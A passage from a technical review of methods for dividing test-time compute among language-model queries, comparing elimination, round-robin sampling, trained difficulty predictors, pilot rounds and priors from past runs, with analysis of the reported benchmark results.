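The system then has to select one response, which loses some of the remaining gain. Under uniform allocation, raising the budget from 4 to 32 adds 27 points of coverage but only 14 points of accuracy. According to Iyengar, coverage generally keeps rising with more responses, while verified success levels off at a ceiling set by the verifier's precision. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations*, which uses elimination as a baseline on several benchmarks, reports mainly coverage on the grounds that accuracy is closely related to it. The two rise together in the table, but a gain in coverage overstates the improvement a user without an answer key would get.

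Counting tokens instead of responses matters more here than on LiveCodeBench. When elimination and uniform allocation use the same number of tokens, elimination's advantage at an average budget of 16 falls from 3.85 to 1.30 points of coverage and from 2.45 to 1.60 points of accuracy. This is probably because elimination moves responses from easy questions to hard ones, where responses tend to be longer.

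The streaming version, which must finish each question before it receives the next, loses no more than 0.6 points of accuracy and still beats uniform allocation. An operator may do slightly worse, because Zuo and Zhu searched for a good cap on the number of responses per question at each budget and do not mention using separate questions for the search.

On AIME25, where elimination stopped when enough answers agreed, accuracy rose by 3.33 percentage points, or one question out of 30, at an average budget of 8.

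For Gemini on MATH-500, Zuo and Zhu report gains of 3.4 points in accuracy and 2.4 in coverage. These numbers are probably swapped. Combined with the relative gains, they imply that uniform allocation has about 93% accuracy and about 91% coverage, but accuracy cannot exceed coverage at the same budget. Either way, a model that starts above 90% has little room to improve, and the gains of 10 points or more all come from much lower starting points.

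### The hardest questions

An algorithm could do better than stopping on success if it recognised which unsolved queries the model has a chance of solving. To test this, Zuo and Zhu selected 56 MATH-500 questions that remained unsolved after 16 responses. (These can't have been 16 uniform responses from Llama-3.2-1B, which leave about 200 questions unsolved.) When they drew 500 responses to each question from Llama-3.2-1B, it solved 13 of the 56.

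These experiments used the answer key as the verifier and measured the share of solvable questions that each rule solved. The entropy rule, which favours questions with varied answers, solved the largest share. It allocated more responses on average to solvable questions than to unsolvable ones.

Zuo and Zhu examined 64 responses per question to find out why. Unsolvable questions had a higher rate of invalid outputs, such as incomplete or badly formatted answers (18.39% compared with 13.10% for solvable ones). Invalid outputs reduce the variety of answers, so average entropy was lower for unsolvable questions (4.33 compared with 4.53). A larger, overlapping set of 71 hard questions had the same pattern.

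The rule therefore responds at least partly to formatting failures. These are a plausible sign that a problem is too hard for a small model, but a stronger model may format its wrong answers correctly. Zuo and Zhu expect the rule to work on other difficult benchmarks if invalid responses can be identified reliably. They did not compare it with the simpler method of counting invalid responses.

There is also little evidence that the rule helps. With 13 solvable questions, each question accounts for 7.7 percentage points, and the plotted results for Llama-3.2-1B reach only about 30%, or about four questions. At an average budget of 32, the best reported setting of the entropy rule scored 21.4% and the best setting of UCB scored 16.1%. That lead is between one and four questions, depending on which set the percentages refer to.

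UCB's results indicate roughly how much such scores vary by chance. With an answer key, UCB should take turns among the unsolved queries, whatever the value of its constant λ. Yet its score at an average budget of 32 was 16.1% with λ = 1, 14.3% with λ = 2 and 12.5% with λ = 3. Zuo and Zhu also report that UCB beat elimination on the hard questions, although the two should sample in the same way. If UCB did use the answer key, these differences are due to chance, and they are not much smaller than the entropy rule's lead.

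The entropy rule outperformed UCB at average budgets of 8, 16 and 32 with every value of λ tested. The results justify testing the rule on more questions, but they are not yet good evidence of how much it helps.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Zuo and Zhu varied K, the number of responses per query in each round, from 1 to 8 on LiveCodeBench. They report that elimination beat uniform allocation with every K, though by less when K was large and the budget small. This cannot be true for every K at the smallest budget, an average of 4 responses per query, if the algorithm respects the limit. With K = 4, the first round uses the whole budget, so elimination is the same as uniform allocation. With K = 8, half of the queries would get no response. At larger budgets the choice of K matters less because the algorithm can run several rounds.

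Varying the score threshold γ between 0.97 and 1 made little difference, though 1 did slightly better. Zuo and Zhu attribute this to the reward model, which gives a score of exactly 1 to answers it classifies as correct. The result may not hold for much lower thresholds or for other verifiers, whose scores may spread over a wider range.

Zuo and Zhu capped the number of responses per query for UCB and the gap rule. On the full MATH-500 set, they set the caps separately for each model, verifier and budget. These caps ranged from 12 to 300, or from 1.5 to 10 times the average budget, and were never higher with the reward model than with the answer key. On the hard questions, they chose the best cap from 36, 48 and 64. They do not report how much a badly chosen cap changes the results.

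With a weaker reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, elimination still beat both baselines at every budget for Llama-3.1-8B. But all the methods were less accurate, scoring roughly 54% to 64%, compared with 60% to 70% with the stronger reward model. The choice of reward model therefore mattered more than the choice of allocation method.

In some cases, the way the reward model received its input affected accuracy more than the allocation method did. The reward model scores solutions step by step, so each solution has to be split into steps. When Zuo and Zhu split the solutions at the language model's own step headings instead of at blank lines, the accuracy of uniform allocation at an average budget of 32 rose from 64.76% to 67.80%. Elimination with the blank-line split reached 66.20%.

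## Whether sampling can replace a trained difficulty predictor

Zuo and Zhu offer their method as an alternative to a difficulty predictor, a separately trained model that estimates how much a query will gain from more responses. But the gains in their experiments came almost entirely from ending sampling on a query once a response succeeded, so the experiments don't show whether sampling can replace a predictor.

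### How a difficulty predictor works

The direct way to measure a query's difficulty is to sample many responses and count the correct ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), an early study of how to choose among test-time methods, used 2,048 responses per problem. Difficulty measured from the model's own responses predicted the benefit of extra compute better than human difficulty labels did. But generating 2,048 responses to decide whether a query needs four or forty would use far more compute than it could save.

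Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, moved this cost into a training stage. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample many responses to each of a large set of training queries, and score them.
2. Train a small model to predict, from the query alone, the gain from each additional response.
3. For a batch of new queries, keep assigning the next response to the query with the largest predicted gain until the budget runs out.

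The predictor is either a two-layer neural network or a lightly fine-tuned copy of the language model. The network's input is the language model's hidden state, the internal numbers the language model computes while reading the query. If each response is either right or wrong, the predictor only has to estimate the pass rate p, because the k-th response to a query adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the expected number of solved queries. This gain shrinks with every response, so giving each new response to the query with the largest predicted gain maximizes the expected number solved, provided the predictions are right.

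On mathematics questions with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, the method matched uniform allocation with 25% to 50% fewer responses at average budgets of 8 or more, but gained little at smaller budgets. On programming problems, the clear gains were at budgets below 8. In chat, where a reward model scored the responses, the method saved at most 10%, and even perfect predictions would have saved only 15% to 25%. These savings are relative to uniform allocation that does not stop when a query is solved. Damani and colleagues did not compare their predictor with round-robin over unsolved queries.

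Later predictors work similarly. The one in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) estimates how varied the model's answers to a question will be, and this estimate sets the number of responses drawn, from one to a fixed maximum. *DiffAdapt* (Liu et al., 2026) uses predicted difficulty to choose among three reasoning modes. This cut token use by up to 22.4% with similar or better accuracy.

### Spending a pilot round instead

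A two-stage method needs no training queries, because it estimates difficulty from a pilot round in which every query gets the same few responses.

Zuo and Zhu describe Damani and colleagues' predictor as a two-stage method, but the two-stage baseline they test is a pilot round. Their results therefore show that elimination beats a pilot round but leave open whether it beats a trained predictor.

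A pilot round makes more sense when there is no verifier to check the answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) uses one with majority voting. Each question first gets two responses. If their final answers agree, the question gets no more, and the questions whose answers differ share the remaining budget equally. Suppose there are 100 questions and a budget of 400 responses. The pilot round uses 200, and if 60 questions produce matching answers, the other 40 get five more responses each. The weakness is that two identical wrong answers also end the sampling.

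With an average of four responses per question, this raised accuracy over uniform allocation by a mean of 2.3 percentage points across five models and five benchmarks. By 16 responses per question, the gain was no longer significant. An older method, which samples each question until the vote is clear enough, did slightly better on the two largest models but cannot guarantee a fixed total budget.

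### The argument for doing without a predictor

The argument that an operator can allocate a budget well by sampling alone has three premises. First, responses reveal how difficult a query is. Second, the same responses may also solve the query, so learning about difficulty is not pure overhead. Third, a predictor requires expensive training data and may fail on a new model or a new type of query.

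Responses do reveal difficulty, sometimes quickly. On two benchmarks with annotated difficulty levels, Nguyen's two pilot responses were a better guide than the annotations. Allocation by annotated level gave 14.1% of questions too few responses for a correct vote, compared with 10.0% for the pilot round. (These figures leave out questions that stayed unsolved after 16 responses.)

With an exact verifier, though, a query needs no more samples after one succeeds, and failures provide very little information about its pass rate. If a query is equally likely to have a pass rate of 0.01 or 0, after 16 failures there is still a 46% chance that it is 0.01. It takes about 300 failures in a row to make 0 twenty times as likely as 0.01.

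How much this matters depends on the batch. The table gives the expected number of solved queries when 100 queries share 1,000 responses and the verifier is exact. Here, a perfect predictor gives the true pass rate of every query.

| Method | Half of pass rates 50%, half 5% | Half of pass rates 5%, half 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 70 | 20 |
| Round-robin over unsolved queries | 94 | 22 |
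| Perfect predictor, numbers fixed in advance | 75 | 32 |
| Perfect predictor, stopping on success | 94 | 47 |

In the first batch, stopping on success helps far more than knowing every pass rate. An operator who already stops on success gains nothing from a predictor. In the second batch, round-robin barely improves on uniform allocation, because half of its attempts go to queries that the model cannot solve. Knowing which queries those are would more than double the number solved, but sampling cannot identify them within the budget.

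Real predictors also handle unsolvable queries poorly. Half of the programming problems in Damani and colleagues' data had a measured pass rate of zero, and at high budgets their batch method did worse than uniform allocation. They blame small prediction errors, such as predicting a 1% pass rate for an impossible query. After six responses to a query with a 50% pass rate, a seventh raises the chance of solving it by less than one percentage point, so the algorithm samples the impossible query instead. The predicted gain from that query takes 69 responses to halve. A second version of the method groups queries into a few bins by predicted pass rate and gives every query in a bin the same number of responses. This version beat uniform allocation at every budget because it treated impossible and nearly impossible queries alike.

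The training data have the same limitation. Damani and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each programming problem, and a problem with a 1% pass rate would have no correct responses about 37% of the time. Unlike an algorithm that starts over with each batch, a predictor can still learn from patterns across thousands of problems.

The claim that the same responses can both measure difficulty and help produce the answer is better supported. With an exact verifier, every response is an attempt at a solution, so measuring difficulty takes no extra compute. Nguyen tested the claim for majority voting by using the pilot responses to guide the allocation but leaving them out of the final vote for questions that got more responses. On the smallest model, average accuracy was 45.0% with uniform allocation, 46.0% with this restricted version and 47.0% with the full method, so about half of the gain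 came from reusing the pilot responses as votes.

### What each approach needs in advance

Training a predictor takes a lot of compute. Damani and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 15,000 mathematics questions, or 1.9 million in total. If the predictor then halves an average budget of 16 responses per query, it saves eight each time and needs 240,000 queries to make up for the responses sampled in training. A busy commercial service could reach that number quickly, but a researcher who tests a model on only 500 questions would not.

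According to Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, the operator must retrain a difficulty predictor for each new domain, language model, decoding strategy or budget. A new budget shouldn't require retraining when responses are simply right or wrong, since the gain at any budget can be calculated from the pass rate. The concern about new domains is reasonable. Damani and colleagues took their programming test problems from the benchmark's training set because the difficulty of the official test problems was distributed very differently. They leave predictors that can handle such a shift to future work.

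However, the data needed to train a predictor may already exist, because a developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning samples and scores many responses to each training query. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a small predictor that learns from those results and can then guide test-time allocation without further training. Having to collect this data is therefore a stronger objection for people who use someone else's model than for its developer. These users may also lack access to the hidden states that many predictors take as input.

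Zuo and Zhu's sampling algorithms need a verifier, a score threshold γ and often a cap on the responses per query. Anyone who uses best-of-N sampling already has a verifier. But best-of-N only compares scores within one query, while a single γ requires scores to be comparable across queries. Jacobson and colleagues point out that reward models trained on human preferences do not give comparable scores across prompts. With such a model, a single γ would stop sampling too early on some queries and too late on others. Zuo and Zhu suggest choosing γ by expert judgement or by cross-validation on a separate training set, so an operator who avoids training a predictor may still need labelled queries.

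### Waiting time

A predictor sets the number of responses for each query before generation starts, so the model can generate them all in parallel if there is enough hardware. An adaptive algorithm has to wait for earlier results before it allocates more responses. In the first batch in the table, a query that stays unsolved gets about 45 responses, one after another. On hardware that can process 100 responses at a time, uniform allocation takes ten rounds and round-robin takes about 45, with much of the hardware idle in most of the later rounds.

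The delay hardly matters in an overnight evaluation, but it does when a person is waiting for an answer. Jacobson and colleagues argue that in a live service it is rarely worthwhile to double the waiting time in order to halve the compute. Their own method for best-of-N sampling draws at most two batches. After the first, it estimates u, the probability that a new response to the same prompt would score below the best one so far. The expected improvement in this quantity from N more responses is

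(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1).

For N = 4, the expected improvement is 0.31 if u is 0.5 but only 0.02 if u is 0.9. The method draws a second batch only if the improvement is worth the extra responses and time it is expected to take. A slow first batch makes a second one less likely, because whatever slowed the first, such as a busy server, will probably slow the second too.

In simulations, the method reached the same reward as best-of-N with less total compute. It still needs some training, because it estimates u with a regression fitted to the scores of other prompts.

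A system has to make some decisions before it samples any response. Damani and colleagues also used a predictor to choose between a small and a larger model for each query. They matched the larger model's results while calling it for only 50% to 75% of queries. An operator could try the small model first and check its response, but every query that then needed the larger model would take longer. A predictor can also assign a query no responses, whereas round-robin has to try each query at least once.

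### Signals that need no training

Nguyen tried several ways to estimate difficulty without training a predictor or sampling a query repeatedly, and most did not help. One group used the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a single response. On the smallest model, these gave average accuracies of 44.4% to 45.0%, no better than the 45.0% for uniform allocation. Estimating difficulty from question length made little difference on any model.

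Nguyen also prompted the language model to classify each question as easy or hard. This adapts an idea from Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Make Every Penny Count*, which uses prior information about difficulty to reduce the compute that majority voting needs. Allocating by these labels was less accurate than uniform allocation on three of the five models, by up to 3.5 points. Bae gained only 1.7 points at most from signals that take little compute, such as text features and difficulty ratings by a language model.

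By contrast, Damani and colleagues' trained predictors correctly classified problems as easier or harder than the median 74% of the time in programming and 84% in mathematics. The models and tasks differ, but a plausible explanation is that a model's hidden states contain information about difficulty that prompting does not reveal.

*DIPA*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports a more favourable result. Its method derives difficulty signals from the language model without training and uses them in a bandit algorithm. On mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks, it significantly outperformed both uniform allocation and allocation methods that require training. Zuo and Zhu's experiments did not include a comparison with trained methods. The result supports their position, although any such comparison depends on how good the trained predictor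 is.

### Letting the model divide its own budget

The simplest alternative is to give the model all the questions at once and let it divide its effort among them. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mock exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question had a stated point value, and the whole exam had one limit on reasoning tokens. The paper tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

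The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, the rank correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it was −0.48, so later questions got much less effort. The correlation with point value was only 0.11. The five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions and spent no tokens on about half. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had also failed when given each one alone with a large budget.

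When instructed to plan the budget, the smaller models worked on 54% of the questions, up from 40%, but did not put more effort into the valuable ones. When the exam began with hard questions worth few points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still started with those, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

Fan and colleagues also gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. In the 5-question exams, the shared budget did better by an average of 2.6 points, but with 20 questions it did worse for all seven models, by an average of 5.0 points. The separate prompts may explain part of that difference, since they keep the questions from interfering with one another. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and stronger models may well allocate a shared budget better. For models like those tested, an operator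 with a long list of questions should divide the budget outside the model, even if only equally.

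## How much prior information about the queries is worth

A difficulty predictor or records of earlier runs can give an operator a prior, which is a belief about each query's pass rate before the current run begins. To see what a prior is worth, we can start with an operator who knows every pass rate exactly and then remove some of that knowledge.

### Known pass rates and no verifier

Without a verifier, the operator cannot stop on success and has to fix the number of responses in advance. As in Damani and colleagues' method, response k + 1 to a query with pass rate p adds

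p(1 − p)^k

to the expected number of solved queries. For a given k, this is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). A first response is worth most on the easiest query, a second on a query with a pass rate of 50%, and a tenth on one with a pass rate of 10%. Very easy queries probably have a correct response already, and very hard ones will probably not get one.

The best division again comes from always giving the next response to the query where it adds most to the expected number solved. Nguyen uses the same rule after the pilot round and credits the proof to a 1966 paper by Fox. Suppose three queries have pass rates of 90%, 30% and 1%, and the budget is six responses. The first two responses to the easy query add 0.9 and 0.09, and the first four to the middle query add 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and 0.103. Any other response would add at most about 0.072, so the best division is 2, 4 and 0. This solves 1.75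 queries on average, compared with 1.52 for two responses each and 1.44 for a division of 1, 2 and 3, which favors the harder queries.

The best division changes with the budget. The 1% query gets no responses until the budget reaches 13. With a budget of 100, the best division gives that query 85 responses and the other two 3 and 12.

Bae gives a general formula that ignores rounding to whole responses. With r = −ln(1 − p), the best number of responses is

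ln(r/λ)/r, or zero if r is at most λ,

where λ depends on the budget. It is roughly the value of one more response at the point where the budget runs out. The table gives the best number of responses for two values of λ.

| Pass rate | Smaller budget (λ = 0.05) | Larger budget (λ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 69 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 29 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

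The number of responses per query forms an inverted U when plotted against difficulty. The peak is at r = eλ, a pass rate of about 13% for the smaller budget and 1.3% for the larger one. Harder queries should get more responses only up to this peak. The M-shaped division in the thresholding problem has a similar explanation, since arms very close to the threshold are not worth sampling on a small budget.

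This result is much older than language models. According to Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986), Bernard Koopman and colleagues founded the field during the Second World War in a US Navy group working on antisubmarine warfare. In one version of their problem, a target is hidden in one of several cells. If each look at the right cell finds the target with probability a, the k-th look is the first to find it with probability a(1 − a)^(k−1), which is also the value of a query's k-th response. Koopman (1957) published the theory of how best to distribute search effort, and Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) gives a rigorous modern account. In one of Koopman's examples, the target's position is normally distributed around a known point. The best plan searches only a disk around that point, and the disk expands as search time increases. The area outside the disk corresponds to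 queries that are too hard for the current budget. Bae credits Koopman and Stone and claims no novelty for the allocation formula.

### Rules that give harder queries more

Many published methods nevertheless give the hardest queries the most attempts. To measure how much this hurts performance, Bae replayed stored responses from earlier studies, mostly the 10,000 per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. Bae gave each allocation rule the true pass rates and an average budget of 16 responses per problem, then compared its gain over uniform allocation with the largest possible gain.

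The best rule from the literature gives each query enough responses for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. A second rule makes the number of responses proportional to 1 − p. A third rule divides the queries into three equal groups by difficulty and gives them responses in the ratio 21:30:45. GSM8K, in the last row, is a set of grade-school mathematics questions.

| Problems and model | Mean pass rate | Largest possible gain (points) | 95% rule | 1 − p rule | Three groups |
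|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 4.8 | 1% | −1% | 0% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

On the five hard sets that Bae tested, no rule captured more than 13% of the possible gain. On the easier sets, the 95% rule captured half or more. It fails on hard sets because a query with a pass rate below 17% needs more than 16 responses for a 95% chance of at least one correct response. When nearly every query is that hard, nearly all of them reach the 16-response cap, and the rule becomes uniform allocation. The grouped rule does worse because it moves responses towards queries that the model almost never solves.

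Whether a set is hard depends on the budget as well as the model. Under uniform allocation, the average number of correct responses per query would be the average budget times the mean pass rate. The 95% rule did well on sets where this number was at least 4 and badly on sets where it was at most 1.5, and no set fell in between.

Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing a language model's compute among queries and found at least 13 that give the hardest queries the most attempts and set none aside. Language models did much of the screening and coding, so the count is approximate. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* is a debatable inclusion. It is on the list because it keeps sampling unsolved queries, but with an exact verifier, doing so amounts to round-robin, which Bae recommends. The survey also does not show that the 13 methods failed in their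 own tests. Of the eight papers with usable figures, five had easier settings in the range where such rules are close to optimal.

The inverted U also depends on success being all or nothing. If instead each response has a quality score, only the best one counts, and the expected shortfall after k responses is b/k^α, Bae shows that the best k is proportional to b^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1, a query with four times as much to gain should get twice as many responses, and no query is hopeless. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay* (Bae, 2026), a companion study of neural networks that plan routes, finds that the gain from reallocation depends on how widely difficulty varies. With right-or-wrong answers, the average difficulty matters more than the spread.

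In practice, the true pass rates are unknown. When Bae replaced them with estimates from a similar model's results on the same problems, the marginal-value rule still gained 3.3 to 6.6 points over uniform allocation for the Pythia models on MATH. With only the benchmark's official difficulty levels, every rule gained about 0.7 points. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to calibrated confidence estimates.

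### Why round-robin is best when the queries look alike

With an exact verifier, the operator learns after each response whether to continue. If a query's pass rate p is known, the next response to it succeeds with probability p, however many earlier responses have failed, so the best plan is to stay with the easiest unsolved query until the model solves it, then move to the next easiest. In the example with three queries and six responses, this raises the expected number solved from 1.75 to 1.84.

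If the pass rates are unknown and the queries look alike at the start, the best policy is again round-robin. For example, if every pass rate from 0 to 1 is initially equally plausible, the next response after f failures is correct with probability 1/(f + 2), which is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The most promising query is therefore always the one with the fewest failures.

Choosing the response with the largest immediate expected gain at each step is not always the best long-run policy. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a person holds a prize of 10, pays 1 to open each box, and can keep only one prize. One box contains 14 with probability 1/2, and another contains 18 with probability 1/5. Opening the first box offers the larger immediate expected gain, but starting with the second gives a higher expected final result, 11.4 instead of 11.3 after fees.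 The optimal policy still ranks the boxes by a single number for each, called the Gittins index, which differs from the immediate expected gain.

The immediate gain from one more response is the right measure for choosing the next query. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem for arms whose expected rewards can only fall as the algorithm pulls them. If those rewards are known, always pulling the arm with the highest current expected reward maximises the total. The theorem assumes that the fall depends only on the number of pulls. For a query it also depends on the result, but either result lowers the value of the next response, because a failure lowers the estimated pass rate and a success leaves nothing more to gain. Since no query becomes more promising with use, the operator gains nothing by delaying the best available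 response.

Round-robin is optimal under the conditions given earlier: independent responses with a fixed pass rate and equal compute, an exact verifier that uses no compute, and queries that differ only in how many times they have failed. An operator can beat round-robin only if one of these conditions fails, and a prior that differs between queries breaks the last one.

### What past results add

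Suppose that 100 queries share 500 responses and that earlier results divide them into two equal groups. Pass rates average 20% in the promising group and 2% in the doubtful one. If they follow suitable beta distributions, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, a query's estimated pass rate after f failures is 1/(5 + f) in the first group and 1/(50 + f) in the second. A promising query then has a higher estimate than an untried doubtful one until it has failed 45 times. An operator who follows these estimates never tries a doubtful query and solves about 45 queries, compared with about 36 under round-robin. If the labels were random and the operator trusted them, the operator would solve about 26.

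Bae tested this with stored responses and an exact verifier, comparing round-robin with three policies that use a prior:

- Thompson sampling draws a random pass rate for each unsolved query from the current belief about that query, and samples the query with the highest draw. Queries with uncertain pass rates therefore get some attempts.
- A version of UCB picks the query with the highest upper confidence bound on its pass rate.
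- The myopic policy picks the query with the highest estimated pass rate.

Bae ran each policy with two priors. The common prior was the same for every query. The history prior used another model's past pass rates on the same queries. Bae sorted the queries into fifths by those rates, then used the distribution of the target model's pass rates on other queries in the same fifth as each query's prior.

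The table shows the share solved by round-robin and the change in points under the other policies. MiniF2F is a set of problems that require formal proofs.

| Problems and model | Average budget | Round-robin | Thompson, history | UCB, history | Myopic, history | Thompson, common prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 4.8% | +7.9 | +8.0 | +7.9 | −0.4 |
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 14.1% | +12.5 | +12.7 | +12.1 | −0.2 |
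| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.5% | +4.0 | +3.8 | +3.7 | −0.1 |
| MiniF2F, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 40.0% | +2.1 | +1.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 64 | 72.4% | +2.1 | +0.7 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 64 | 90.3% | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

With the common prior, no policy beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points in any of 18 settings, as the theory predicts. With history from the larger Pythia-6.9B, Thompson sampling raised the share of the 128 MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from about 14% to 27%. The three policies differed little on the hard sets, where having the history mattered far more than the choice of policy.

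Bae also estimated an upper limit for a policy that knew every pass rate. For Pythia-1.4B with an average budget of 16, this limit is about 17 points above round-robin, and the history prior provided roughly 70% of that gain. For Gemma-2B at the same budget, the limit is nearly 16 points, but history from Llama-3-8B added only about 3.

An operator's own records may be less useful than the histories Bae used in these experiments, which came from data with 10,000 responses per problem. With only 16 responses to a query, an operator could not reliably tell whether it was very hard or impossible.

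### How accurate the prior has to be

To test how much the history's accuracy matters, Bae added noise to it and rebuilt the prior. Bae measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the history and the true pass rates, which is 1 if both put the queries in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Pythia-1.4B, Thompson sampling's gain fell from 12.2 points at a correlation of 0.93 to 4.2 at 0.67 and 0.6 at 0.42. At 0.29, Thompson sampling lost 0.8 points.

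The break-even correlation was between 0.3 and 0.4 for Thompson sampling and about 0.55 for the myopic policy on Gemma-2B. These figures apply to particular problems and budgets, so they are not general thresholds. A prior just above break-even also helps little, since most of the gain had disappeared by the time the correlation fell to 0.67.

The losses from poor priors were small, at most about 2 points in this experiment, because Bae fitted each prior to measured results. If a signal is useless, the target model's pass rates have much the same distribution in each fifth, so the policy behaves almost like round-robin. The operator with random labels loses much more by trusting them without checking.

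The next table compares possible sources of a prior, mostly on problem sets with mean pass rates below 10%. The exception is the dissimilar model, which Bae tested on MATH with Llama-3-8B. The average budget was again 16.

| Source of the prior | Rank correlation with true pass rates | Change from round-robin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics of the problem text | 0.05 to 0.23 | no gain |
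| Difficulty judged by Gemini or Claude | 0.36 to 0.40 for Pythia, 0.58 for Gemma-2B | −0.1 to +1.7 |
| Past runs of a dissimilar model | 0.42 | −1.1 |
| 16 new responses from a smaller model, charged to the budget | not reported | −4.2 to −1.7 |
| Past runs of a related model | 0.69 to 0.93 | +3.4 to +13.7 |

Gemini and Claude agreed closely about which problems were hard, but their judgments matched the difficulty for stronger models better than for weak ones. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.81 for Llama-3-70B and only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models. Showing the judge 20 problems that Pythia-1.4B had solved or failed only raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.40. For weak models, difficulty guesses based on the text therefore barely reach break-even. They could be more useful for a strong model on problems that it mostly fails, but Bae did not test that case.

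### When a good prior does harm

A high correlation does not guarantee a gain. Bae generated new responses to 200 hard MATH-500 problems with models from the Qwen2.5 family. For the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), a history prior added about 2 points at an average budget of 4 and essentially nothing at 16. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, round-robin already solved 91% of the problems at a budget of 16. A history prior from the 7-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.77, but it lowered Thompson sampling's score by 4.2 points and UCB's by 10.9.

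On an easy set, gains are possible only on the few queries that remain unsolved. If the related model failed on some of these, the prior assigns them a very low chance of success, and the policy withholds responses that round-robin would have given them.

Bae's remedy is tempering, which mixes each query's history prior with the common prior. Suppose the history prior puts a query's pass rate at zero, the common prior puts it at 60%, the average over all queries, and the history prior gets a weight of 0.75. The estimate for the query becomes 0.25 × 60% = 15%, so the query receives compute after repeated failures have pushed the estimates for other queries below 15%.

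With a weight of 0.75, Thompson sampling kept 2.4 points of its 2.9-point gain on the hard set at a budget of 4 and no longer lost anything on the easy set. But Bae chose this weight after seeing the results. Choosing it by cross-validation, as originally planned, kept 1.6 points of the gain and limited the loss on the easy set to 0.5 points. Tempering is probably worthwhile, but the evidence comes from one model family and 30 replays.

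Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence, since training returns to the same queries many times. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) uses Thompson sampling on each query's past results to choose queries of intermediate difficulty. Such a method has few past results to use at the start of training, so *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) begins with results from a smaller model. The training algorithm learns only from queries whose eight responses include both correct and incorrect answers. Sha and colleagues prove that a prior common to all queries gives every query the same score, so it cannot identify the useful ones.

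The smaller model answered each of 250 problems 16 times, but Sha and colleagues gave these results the weight of only about four observations because they came from a different model. The resulting prior cut the share of uninformative queries in the first ten training steps by 55% compared with the same method starting from a common prior, but final accuracy was about the same. In a separate test with another selection method, the prior saved about 875 of the larger model's responses per run, while creating it took 4,000 responses from the smaller model. The prior therefore reduces total compute only if several runs share it, though fewer than five may be enough because the smaller model's responses use less compute.

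### Whether a predictor is still needed

These results only partly support doing without a difficulty predictor. With an exact verifier, an operator can match round-robin without a predictor, and round-robin already provides most of the gain over uniform allocation that Zuo and Zhu reported. But to beat round-robin, an operator needs information that distinguishes between unsolved queries with the same number of failures. More sophisticated sampling rules did not help in Bae's tests without such information.

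A trained predictor is one possible source of prior information. Assuming that predicted and true difficulty are jointly normal, the accuracy with which Damani and colleagues' predictors separate easier from harder problems implies rank correlations of about 0.67 in programming and 0.87 in mathematics. Both are well above Bae's break-even range. The conversion is rough, especially for programming, where many problems had a measured pass rate of zero. Still, it suggests that a good predictor could beat round-robin on hard queries, though neither Damani and colleagues nor Bae tested this.

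Past results are the better-tested source of prior information, but they apply only to recurring queries, as in training, regression tests and repeated evaluation of new model versions. The evidence comes from one author, Bae, and mostly from replays of older models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the gain for current frontier models is unknown. The gain also depends on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. An operator who has past results can check how well they correlate with the new model's pass rates on a sample of the queries. If the correlation is low, round-robin is the better choice. For queries that nobody has run before, Bae found no prior that reliably improved results.

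## What verifier errors do to the gains

The gains from a prior in the last section came from replays with an exact verifier. Most verifiers accept a share α of wrong responses (false acceptances) and reject a share β of correct ones (false rejections). *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives examples of both. Unit tests can miss edge cases and so pass faulty programs, and checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. With a learned verifier, raising the score threshold γ lowers α but raises β.

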